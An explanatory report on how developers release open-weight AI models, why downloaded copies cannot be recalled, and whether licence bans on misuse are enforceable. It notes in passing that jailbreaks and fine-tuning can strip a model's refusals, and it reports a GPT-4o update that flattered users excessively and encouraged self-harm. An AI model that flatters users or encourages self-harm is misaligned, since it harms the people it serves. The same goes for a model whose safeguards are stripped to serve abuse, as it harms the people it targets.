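# Sharing a capable AI system freely: how developers release models to communities and what safety conditions they can attach

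## What does a developer hand over when it shares an AI system?

Developers train a modern AI model, such as one behind a chatbot or coding assistant, by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. The weights determine how the model behaves, and whoever has them can run it. A company can share its model by keeping the weights on its own servers and answering requests from there, giving the weights to chosen users, or publishing them for anyone to download. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever its licence and whether or not its data and code are public.

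Open-weight models are now a large part of the field, and the best of them are close to the best models that anyone sells. Hugging Face, which runs a well-known website for sharing models (a "model hub"), counted more than 3 million public models there in autumn 2026. It put the leading open-weight models two to five months behind the best closed ones on some benchmarks, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). In October the French company Mistral published a model with a trillion weights, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

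### Weights and the means to run them

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of two open-weight models. The larger has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 61 gigabytes, which a fast home connection can download in an hour or two. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 240 years on a single chip. Anyone who downloads the file gets the result of that training without paying for it.

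To run the model, a user loads the weights into a computer's memory, usually on a graphics processor (GPU). Software splits the user's text into short pieces called tokens and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The larger OpenAI model fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes, because OpenAI stored most of the weights at low precision, about four bits each. This form of compression is called quantization. The user must also format each conversation as OpenAI did in training, or the model performs worse.

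Many models need far more than this. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, priced the hardware for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Even at reduced precision, it needed eight H100 GPUs at about $25,000 each, or at least $200,000 before the cost of servers. They use the example to distinguish releasing a component from making it usable, which people often confuse. A laboratory can publish weights that hardly any university can afford to run. Usability depends on resources (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill a user needs) and utility, such as the languages a model handles well. A simple chat window can widen a model's use more than publishing its weights, including among people with bad intentions.

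A developer cannot count the price of hardware as a safety measure, because it does not control that price. Users can rent GPUs by the hour, other people compress the model, and hosting companies run it for a fee per token. Still, cost affects which models people use. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a developer survey in which infrastructure cost was the most common complaint about open models, at 27%.

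### What stays on the developer's servers

OpenAI runs filters on ChatGPT that check requests and answers. It also monitors for patterns of misuse, limits the number of requests, and can close accounts. A download of a model's weights does not include these provider-side safeguards. OpenAI says some businesses that adopt its open-weight models will have to build extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products.

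Training puts built-in safeguards into the weights themselves, so every copy starts with them. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of harmful requests, and filtered hazardous biological material out of the training text to reduce the models' knowledge of it. But anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. OpenAI accepts that determined attackers could remove the refusals this way, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access. How well built-in safeguards can resist fine-tuning is a separate research problem.

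A downloaded model also doesn't update automatically. A provider can replace a hosted model overnight, sometimes without telling anyone, and Solaiman and colleagues count a fixed version as an advantage of running a model locally. A hospital that has tested one version, for example, may want to keep using it. But if the developer finds a dangerous flaw, only users who choose to download the correction will get it.

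Even with safeguards around hosted models, users trick them into giving forbidden answers with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks. But the provider has a chance to notice and respond.

### From internal use to public download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the usual choice between "open" and "closed" with a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. The levels are based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022, which range from Google's image generator Imagen at the closed end to BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built in public, at the open end.

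The scale mixes what a developer releases with when it does so. A staged release is a timetable, with a decision at each step on whether to go further, and a developer can apply it to hosted access or to weights. OpenAI did the latter in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Sorted by what outsiders actually receive, the options look like this:

| Option | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do |
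|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, or an announcement | Everything |
| Hosted access | Answers, through a website, app or API | Monitor, filter, close accounts, change or withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customised version that stays on the provider's servers | The same, and inspect the data that customers train on |
| Vetted download | The weights, after approval | Choose the recipients, then rely on their promises |
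| Public download | The weights, for anyone | Publish newer versions, ask hubs to delete copies |
| Fully open release | Weights, training data and code | The same as for public download |

The big step is from hosted fine-tuning to vetted download, because the recipient then holds a copy of the model. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model through the API can weaken its refusals, even by accident, but the provider can still switch the altered model off. With a vetted download, the developer depends on every recipient to keep the copy from spreading. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable models because researchers share files within their circles, though it does create a barrier. Staged release can fail in a similar way. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

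### Open-weight and open source

Companies often call their downloadable models "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, considers an AI system open source only if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

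Few well-known models qualify. In trials by volunteers, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit groups, met the definition, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the required account of the data.

Some critics think even this standard is too lax because it lets a developer describe data it cannot share instead of publishing it. *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that banning undisclosed data would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law forbids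 sharing patient records, and that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the original data.

The distinction matters less for preventing harm than the intensity of this dispute suggests, because a misuser needs little besides the weights, although Solaiman warns that people can also repurpose training code for harmful ends. Missing data and code mainly hinder auditors, who cannot trace a bias or a flaw to its origin. The definition sets no safety conditions. It requires that people be free to use the system "for any purpose", so a model whose licence forbids particular uses does not meet it.

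### One model in many hands

Redistribution means that someone who received a model passes it, or an altered version of it, on to others. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provides an example.

Moonshot can monitor and block customers of its own hosted service, but it cannot see how people use copies of the published weights. A model hub can require an account, put the files behind a request form or delete them, but it sees only downloads, not use. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, listed 410,100 downloads in thirty days for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That figure doesn't show how many people downloaded the model or what they did with it.

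Mirrors are additional copies of a model hosted elsewhere, created by developers or volunteers. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how Alibaba publishes its Qwen models both on Hugging Face and on its own hub, ModelScope. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face on Unsloth, a community account that republishes models in compressed form. A mirror's operator can delete only its own copy. Mistral released Mixtral through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no operator to ask to delete it.

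A derivative is a model made by altering another, such as by retraining, merging or compressing it. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without announcing that it was built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that an outside developer found out within hours by routing the tool's traffic through a program on their own computer and reading the model's name in it. Cursor then confirmed the origin. Moonshot backed Cursor's account and said that the work had gone through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Moonshot therefore had a business relationship to rely on, but Alibaba can hardly have one with the makers of the more than 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen models.

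Fireworks also serves Kimi K2.5 to Microsoft's customers, and Microsoft's *FW Kimi K2.5* warns them that the two companies share data. Like any provider of hosted access, a host such as Fireworks can monitor requests, filter them and cut off a customer. It applies these safeguards under its own rules, although it did not train the model. Cursor, as the maker of the application, can also close an end user's account. But when an end user downloads the weights and runs them on a private machine, no host or application maker is involved. Nobody else can see how that person uses the model, or stop the use without seizing the machine.

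### Why developers share, and why it worries people

Developers and their supporters give several reasons for accepting this loss of control. Researchers need the weights to study how models work internally. Hospitals and banks can run a model without sending confidential data to its maker. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. 凤凰网 gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, which GLM-5.2 beat in a test of web page design. Supporters also argue that if a few rich companies hold all the capable models, those companies decide whose languages and needs count. As a contrasting example, Mozilla points to a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Developers can have commercial motives too. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) finds a range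 of commercial strategies behind China's open-weight models, with government support playing a substantial part.

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack, a weapon or fake sexual images of a classmate can also download a capable model, train it to stop refusing, use it without being monitored and share the altered version. The developer cannot recall the copies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* brought these risks to a general audience in October 2026. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may soon be available for download.

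How much of this harm to attribute to a particular release depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. A hardware shop that starts selling bolt cutters adds very little to bicycle theft if three other shops in town already sell them, but it might add a good deal if it is the first to sell them within a day's travel. OpenAI applied this idea to gpt-oss. It deliberately trained the larger gpt-oss model for misuse and found that existing open models still came close to it on most biological tests.

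Marginal risk has a weakness as a measure because every release raises the baseline for the next one, so many small increases can add up to a large one without any one release adding much. NTIA, the US government agency that advised the White House on open-weight models, adopted marginal risk as its standard but added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. It also noted that most research examines models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may emerge only after people have downloaded them.

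## Can a model be recalled after people have downloaded it?

A developer cannot take back copies of an open-weight model that people already have. It can only make further copies harder to find, or persuade people to stop using the ones they have.

Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which removed the faulty one for everybody. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it released for download later that year. They put that model's downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month.

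The power to withdraw a hosted model helps only if the provider uses it, and it doesn't undo harm already done. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) describes how users of xAI's model Grok turned photographs of real people into sexual images around the start of 2026, at a peak rate of 7,751 an hour. xAI hosted the model, so it could have switched the feature off at any time.

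### What each lever reaches

After publication, a developer can try six things:

| Lever | Copies it reaches | Copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | The developer's own download page | Everything people have downloaded or re-uploaded |
| Ask a hub to remove copies and derivatives | Those the hub can find and agrees to delete | Other hubs, private machines, disguised uploads |
| End the licence | Users who obey, or whom a court can reach | Anonymous users and those who ignore it |
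| Ask cloud hosts to stop serving the model | Copies that hosting companies run for customers | Home computers, and rented machines whose owner doesn't know what runs on them |
| Publish a corrected version | Users who choose to switch | Users who prefer the old version |
| Warn downstream users | People who see the notice and act on it | Users of renamed derivatives, and anyone who wants the flaw |

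Ending a licence may have legal effect, but it doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The other measures have been used before, mostly with image generators, because people began misusing those early and on a large scale.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company, created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022, and Stability AI paid for the computing. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a public index of billions of images on the web. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the index included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media reported more than 3,000 suspected cases and said outside bodies had confirmed about a third of them. LAION, the non-profit that published the index, took it offline immediately.

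The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months, until Runway deleted it in August 2024. It was then the most popular image generator on the site, with over 6 million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an article by researchers who had been pressing the companies to act. They believed their questions had prompted the deletion. Runway instead called it a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported.

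None of the companies took charge of the remaining copies. Hugging Face told the researchers that it had not itself removed the model. Stability AI said it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. Civitai, a hub for image models, kept the model and hundreds of derivatives. It said it did not know what data Runway had used and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

Other people have since put the model back on Hugging Face. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* includes a file that is "hash-identical" to Runway's. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so two files with the same hash are for practical purposes the same file. An account called ZXC172 copied Comfy-Org's version to *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*. Users whose software fetched the model from Runway's page can switch to one of these copies by changing only the address in one line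 of code. DeepInfra, a company that runs models for paying customers, also listed version 1.5 after Runway withdrew it.

Some months after the deletion, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) still found more than 3 million monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, down from 6 million. Runway's decision probably did not cause the whole fall, since Flux, a stronger open-weight image generator, came out in the same month as the deletion and drew users away.

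### Removal by hubs

A hub can search its whole collection, so it can find and remove copies and derivatives that other users posted. In May 2025 Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies and new laws. Most of these models are small add-ons that change what a base model such as Stable Diffusion draws. Hawkins and colleagues found that someone can make one from as few as 20 photographs of a person, in about 15 minutes, on a good home computer.

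Civitai deleted at least 50,000 AI models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which used data from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. By July 2025 volunteers had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The volunteers organised the work in a chat group, shared a program that uploaded files in batches, and gave the models names such as "Test model" so that nobody would find them by searching for a celebrity. A separate website directed users from each deleted model to its new copy. More copies may remain in places that hosting sites cannot check, such as the users' own machines and private channels mentioned in Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

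The journalist at 404 Media found the copies through a list of the deleted files' hashes, and Hugging Face could have done the same. But a hash search finds only exact copies. Comfy-Org, for example, also offers a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at lower numerical precision, which produces nearly the same pictures but has a different hash. To catch altered copies, a hub would have to compare the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether two models share an origin, but running them across more than 3 million public models would take a lot of work.

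Hubs also decide what to remove and how fast. The 5,000 models were still available more than a week after the news about them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found one for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, which had been available for almost five months. Hugging Face later removed some of these tools, but in June 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others, all in breach of the company's content policy. A developer that asks a hub to remove a model depends on the same staff and priorities.

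Even so, the Civitai ban had some effect. The copies 404 Media reported amount to about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted, although the volunteers were still at work and had hidden what they uploaded. Kamachee and colleagues argue that making models harder to get reduces harm even when determined people still find them, because many of those who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare it with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. These measures affect casual users, and would probably do less to stop a skilled group that wants a model for a cyberattack, since it needs only one copy.

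### Mixtral and the copies without a host

Mistral first published Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent in December 2023, so no hub operator could remove it in response to a complaint. A BitTorrent link identifies files by their hash instead of by the address of a server. A user's program checks each piece it receives against its hash, then offers it to others. Mistral's own computer had to stay online only until the other users had a complete set of pieces between them. After that, the company could have deleted the link and switched off its machine, and downloads would have continued for as long as anyone kept sharing. NTIA says BitTorrent's designers built it to evade control by any one party.

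Mixtral's release shows how distribution through BitTorrent works but not how a recall would go, because Mistral was not trying to recall the model. Avoiding BitTorrent gives a developer only limited protection, since anyone who downloads a model from a hub can share it that way afterwards. The developer still has some influence over how many people find the model. GitHub, a large website for sharing code, told NTIA that most things people post on the internet stay obscure until a platform makes them visible. A model that forty people downloaded before its developer deleted it may therefore disappear in practice, although the developer cannot check whether it has.

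People who download a model too large to run at home need somewhere else to run it. NTIA notes that people tend to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive takedown requests. If a developer persuaded the main hosting companies to stop serving a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which needed eight data-centre GPUs, most casual users would lose access. Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, runs on an ordinary gaming computer, so its users don't need a hosting company. Even with the largest models, a customer can rent bare machines and load the weights without telling the machines' owner what they are.

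### Corrected versions and warnings

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, after filtering adult images out of the training data. The filter appears to have worked. Kamachee and colleagues counted 186 derivatives of the 2.x versions on Civitai with tags for sexual content, against 37,075 for the 1.x versions. Other differences between the versions may explain part of the gap, since users also complained that 2.0 was poor at drawing celebrities and imitating artists.

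Stable Diffusion 2.0 failed to replace the older versions because people who wanted sexual images kept using those. One forum user wrote that the community had "abandoned" 2.0 for this reason. A new version without a harmful ability appeals to users who never wanted that ability, such as a company that is afraid of embarrassing output. Stability AI's next major model, SDXL, has 19,015 derivatives on Civitai with tags for sexual content, and Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company had gone back to training on sexual images.

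A more basic problem with warnings is that the developer of a public download usually has no list of who has the model, let alone of who got it from someone else. A car maker that finds faulty brakes can write to the registered owners, but the model's developer must rely on notices that people pass along with the files. Runway's statement about maintenance included no safety warning for them to pass along. Comfy-Org's description of its copy says that the model is old and kept for purposes such as testing, but does not mention the abuse images in the training data.

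### How many derivatives would a recall have to reach?

Alibaba's Qwen models show how widely a model family can spread. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of them on its hub in August 2026, in a report quoted by Constellation Research, and 180 to 210 more were appearing every day. At that rate, a complete list would be missing about 1,300 models after a week. In the same month, Alibaba reported more than 300,000 derivatives and over 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026). These Qwen figures cover a family of more than 460 models. Hawkins and colleagues cite an earlier study that found over 100,000 fine-tuned variants of the Stable Diffusion family of image generators on Civitai alone.

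The counts differ because they depend on how uploaders label their models. In mid-2025, more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face named a Qwen model as their base, while over 200,000 carried a Qwen tag. Neither figure includes models that companies build on Qwen but don't publish, and a developer may not announce which model it used, as happened with Cursor's Composer 2. The tests of common origin that Casper and colleagues describe could reveal some undeclared derivatives, but only if an investigator can obtain the weights.

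### The value of waiting

Because recalls work so poorly, developers benefit from learning as much as possible about a model while they can still withdraw it. An example with invented numbers shows how much a month of hosted access might help.

Suppose that a hosted model brings a benefit of 1 a month. An open-weight model brings 1.5, because people can also adapt it and run it privately. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and a dangerous model does harm of 20 a month for as long as people can use it. One month of use reveals the danger, and the developer then withdraws the model if it still can. Over 12 months the expected results are:

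| Plan | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at once | 12 × 1.5 = 18 | 0.1 × 12 × 20 = 24 | −6 |
| Host only, withdraw if dangerous | 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.9 | 0.1 × 1 × 20 = 2 | 8.9 |
| Host for one month, then open if safe | 0.9 × 17.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 15.85 | 0.1 × 1 × 20 = 2 | 13.85 |

The figure of 17.5 is the benefit of a safe model that the developer hosts for one month and then makes openly available for eleven. Waiting reduces the benefit by only half a unit if the model is safe, and prevents eleven months of harm if it is dangerous.

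The answer changes if existing models would cause most of the harm anyway. Suppose 90% of it would happen without this release, so that the marginal harm of a dangerous model is 2 a month instead of 20. Opening at once then gives 18 − 2.4 = 15.6, almost the same as waiting a month, which gives 15.85 − 0.2 = 15.65. Never opening the model gives only 10.7 and becomes the worst choice. People who agree that nobody can recall published weights can therefore still disagree about whether to publish them, because they estimate the marginal risk differently.

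These results assume that the danger appears within a month. If it doesn't, the developer opens a dangerous model a month late, and the result is −6.5, slightly worse than opening at once. With the original numbers, a 3% chance of noticing the danger is enough to make the month worthwhile, but with the low marginal harm the chance has to be above 90%. A longer wait helps when a danger takes longer to appear. If it appears only after six months, hosting the model for those six months and then opening it if it is safe gives 2.1, compared with −6.5 for opening it after one month.

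A month of hosting Stable Diffusion might have revealed little. The Stanford researchers reported the abuse images more than a year after the first version came out, and much of the later misuse relied on fine-tuning tools that outsiders built once they had the weights. The example also leaves out that the provider's safeguards would probably make a month of hosted access less harmful than a month of open access, which favours waiting. A leak during that month, like that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, would remove this advantage.

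### Do old models become harmless?

One counterargument is that being unable to recall a model matters less over time, because better models make it obsolete and society learns to defend itself against what it can do.

Flux provides some support for the first half of the reply. Among the variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, 29% of those based on Flux imitated identifiable people, compared with 7% of those based on Stable Diffusion. By December 2024, four months after Flux came out, such variants made up 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai. People who made deepfakes evidently moved to the better tool. But Stable Diffusion lost importance because another company had published a more useful model, which nobody could recall either, so the people in the pictures were no safer.

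A model can also become more dangerous after its release, even though the published weights stay the same. When Stable Diffusion first appeared in August 2022, people who misused it for sexual deepfakes mostly targeted celebrities. A month later, other researchers published DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator a particular person's appearance from three to five photographs. Kamachee and colleagues describe how this and similar tools extended the threat to anyone with a few pictures online. Casper and colleagues report that language models can also improve after release, because a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason in repeated steps, can raise its abilities well above those its developer advertised.

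Old models also remain in heavy use. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face date from 2022 and none from 2026, according to a summary of the hub's figures by baeke.info (2026). Many of these downloads are of small components that run in the background of other software, so they are weak evidence about misuse, but they do show that people keep using models that work after newer ones appear.

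Whether defences catch up depends on the type of harm. An old model that can find only security flaws that software makers have since fixed is of little use against an up-to-date computer, but there is no comparable fix for a person whose photographs are already public.

Even if the reply is correct, it doesn't favour immediate release. Suppose that, with the example's original numbers, new defences end all harm after three months. Immediate release then gives 18 − 6 = 12, less than the 13.85 from waiting a month. A developer that waits can also publish the dangerous model once the defences are in place, which raises its result to 15.2.

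## Can licence terms stop people from using a shared model to do harm?

A developer can forbid specific uses in a model's licence, such as harassment or fraud, but anyone who has the weights can still run the model for them. These clauses, called use restrictions, have an effect only when users obey them or somebody enforces them. As of December 2026, no court appears to have enforced one against a user of an open-weight model, and some large developers have stopped writing them.

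### Four kinds of licence

| Licence | Forbidden uses | What a redistributor must pass on | Developer's right to end use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 (DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss, Gemma 4) | None | The licence text and notices | None for misuse |
| Responsible AI Licences (BLOOM, early Stable Diffusion) | A list in the licence, including harassment and medical advice | The licence, with the same bans as binding terms | May restrict use that breaches the licence |
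| Llama 4 licence | Illegal uses and those in Meta's acceptable use policy | A copy of the licence, a notice and a "Built with Llama" label | May terminate after a breach; the user must then delete the model |
| Gemma terms (models before Gemma 4) | Illegal uses and those in Google's prohibited use policy | A copy of the terms, with the bans as binding terms | May restrict use or terminate; the user must then delete the model and its derivatives |

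Programmers have used the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences for ordinary software for decades, and neither restricts what people do with the product. OpenAI added a separate usage policy when it published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. As dkundel-openai and Enes's *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY* shows, the policy is two sentences long and requires only that users comply with applicable law, which they already had to do.

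Responsible AI Licences allow free use and redistribution but ban certain uses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes several of these bans from Stable Diffusion's licences. Users may not use the model to harass or defame people, spread verifiably false information in order to harm others, or "provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must bind the next recipient to the same bans, an obligation known as a flow-down duty.

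A person accepts Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) by clicking a button or by using the model. The licence incorporates a separate policy that lists banned uses. Meta's policy for Llama 2 banned using the model for violence, terrorism, harassment, impersonation and the unlicensed practice of professions such as medicine. With Llama 3.2, Meta added a ban on removing the model's safety measures. Anyone who redistributes the model must supply a copy of the licence but does not have to write the bans into their own contracts.

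Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* are stricter on that point. A redistributor must include the bans "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement that covers the model, and must tell later users about them. A company that only offers Gemma through an API also counts as a distributor. The terms extend to a new model trained on Gemma's answers to perform similarly to it. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", although it has no technical means of reaching a copy on a private computer.

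Google has since dropped these terms for its newest models in favour of Apache 2.0. It announced the switch in *Gemma 4* (2026), praising the licence's "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". The older terms still apply to earlier Gemma models. With R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek similarly switched from a licence that listed banned uses to the MIT licence. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Stability AI replaced a Responsible AI Licence with its own licence, which also forbids using the model or its pictures to build a competing foundation model.

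Meta has kept its bans. With Llama 3.1 it dropped a rule against using Llama's output to improve other language models, and instead required developers to put "Llama" in the names of the resulting models. An August 2026 edit to the Llama 3 licence changed the web address of the use policy but not its substance, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to terms.

### Finding the breach and the user

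Suppose a man fine-tunes a Llama model at home, uses it to write hundreds of abusive messages to a former colleague, and sends them from fake accounts. Meta's policy forbids this. To enforce the policy, Meta would have to discover the breach, identify him, have a valid legal claim against him and obtain an effective remedy.

Meta cannot see what the man's computer produces. It asks the public to report violations, and the copy of the Llama 4 policy at ScanCode LicenseDB lists the addresses for reports. The colleague could report the messages, but would probably not know that Llama was involved, because the messages do not name the model that wrote them.

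The breaches that come to light tend to involve companies with public products, which outsiders can examine, and to concern credit rather than harm. Cursor's undeclared use of Kimi K2.5 raised a licence question because Moonshot's modified MIT licence requires large commercial users to name the model. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* leaves open whether Cursor met that requirement. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that in the same month the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original MIT licence file.

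Even if Meta learned about the messages, it would have only the account names. It might have a record of the user if they downloaded the model from its own page, but not if they used a mirror. Meta could ask a court to make the messaging service disclose who owns the accounts, but only as part of a lawsuit, which requires a legal claim.

### Does the developer have a legal claim?

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that licence terms may not stop harmful use. A software licence normally relies on copyright. Copying a program without the owner's permission is illegal, and the licence grants that permission on certain conditions. A user who breaks a condition infringes the copyright. If nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, people don't need permission to copy them, so the developer can't enforce the conditions by threatening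 to withdraw it.

American copyright protects what human authors create. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt for an image generator to instructions for a commissioned artist, where the customer describes a picture but the artist decides how to make it. Henderson and Lemley apply this reasoning to training, where engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and Henderson and Lemley consider weights largely functional. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, takes a similar view and adds that weights don't fit patent law either, since they are not discrete inventions.

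Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though a machine generates it and people can't easily read it. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and no human wrote an earlier version of the weights. The developer could also claim copyright in its collection of training data, but it mostly gathered that data automatically from other people's websites, and the United States has no separate right in databases. Arguing that the weights contain copies of protected works would be risky for a company that authors are suing over such copies. The code that runs a model is probably copyrighted, but users can run the weights with other software.

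Even a developer with a valid copyright in a model might not be able to use it against someone who uses the model for abusive messages. American courts distinguish licence conditions, whose breach is copyright infringement, from promises that only contract law can enforce. A 2010 appeals court ruling requires a condition to have some connection to the owner's rights under copyright, such as the right to control copying, and a ban on harassment has little connection to those rights.

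The developer might therefore turn to contract law, which does not require copyright but binds only people who agreed to the terms. Meta asks users to click a button before they download Llama from its official pages, and American courts usually accept that as agreement. Many copies circulate without this step. Google wrote its terms to cover Gemma "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", but most American courts require that a user had reasonable notice of the terms. Someone who got the model from a page that never mentioned the terms has a good defence.

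There is a further obstacle called pre-emption. In the United States contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that would amount to a private copyright. Courts disagree about how far this goes:

- In 1996 a federal appeals court enforced a licence that came inside a software box, in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*. It reasoned that a contract affects only the parties to it, so it is not equivalent to copyright.
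- In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius said that Google had broken its terms by copying the transcriptions, but the court found that it was really trying to control copying.
- In 2024 Judge Alsup, a federal trial judge in northern California, rejected X's claim against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts and sold the data. The judge held that X was using standard terms to build a copyright system of its own.

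Meta and Google both chose California law for their licences, and Google requires disputes to go to courts in Santa Clara County, which is in Judge Alsup's district. Other judges there do not have to follow his ruling, but if a developer sued over a use restriction, the defendant would probably cite it.

Henderson and Lemley give the best reply to their own argument. A ban on harassment restricts what a person does to others, not whether they may copy something, so a court could enforce it without creating a private copyright. They compare this to a case in which surfers sued the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch for using their photograph and names in its advertising and selling copies of the shirts they wore. The surfers' claim survived because it concerned the use of their identities, and the company had done much more than reprint a photograph. Judge Alsup also accepted that state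 privacy laws do not raise this problem. Henderson and Lemley conclude that narrow bans on harmful conduct may survive if the user actually accepted them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*, and that bans on competing with the developer are the least likely to survive.

A contract claim against the man is therefore plausible if he clicked "I Accept" on Meta's page, but it probably fails if he downloaded a derivative from someone who had removed the licence.

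Other laws offer developers little help. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a person does not break the federal anti-hacking law merely by misusing a system they are allowed to access. Removing the refusals from downloaded weights is even harder to call hacking, since the user already has the entire model. The Copyright Office has also said that bypassing a model's guardrails does not count as breaking a digital lock under copyright law.

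### Remedies and actual cases

If Meta did win, a court could award damages or order the man to stop. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the party that sued, and Meta would struggle to show that the messages had cost it money. The colleague suffered the harm but has no contract with the man. Meta could also end the licence, which would oblige him to delete the model, but it couldn't check that he had. An order to stop might be more effective, because defying a court can lead to fines or prison, but the colleague could seek one under harassment law without involving Meta.

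As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, though there had been many opportunities. For example, Stable Diffusion's licence forbids the kind of abuse involved in making sexual images of people without their consent, and many people had used the model to make such images. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued operators of websites that produced these images with altered open-weight models, but the lawsuit relied on California's law against unfair business practices and did not need the licence.

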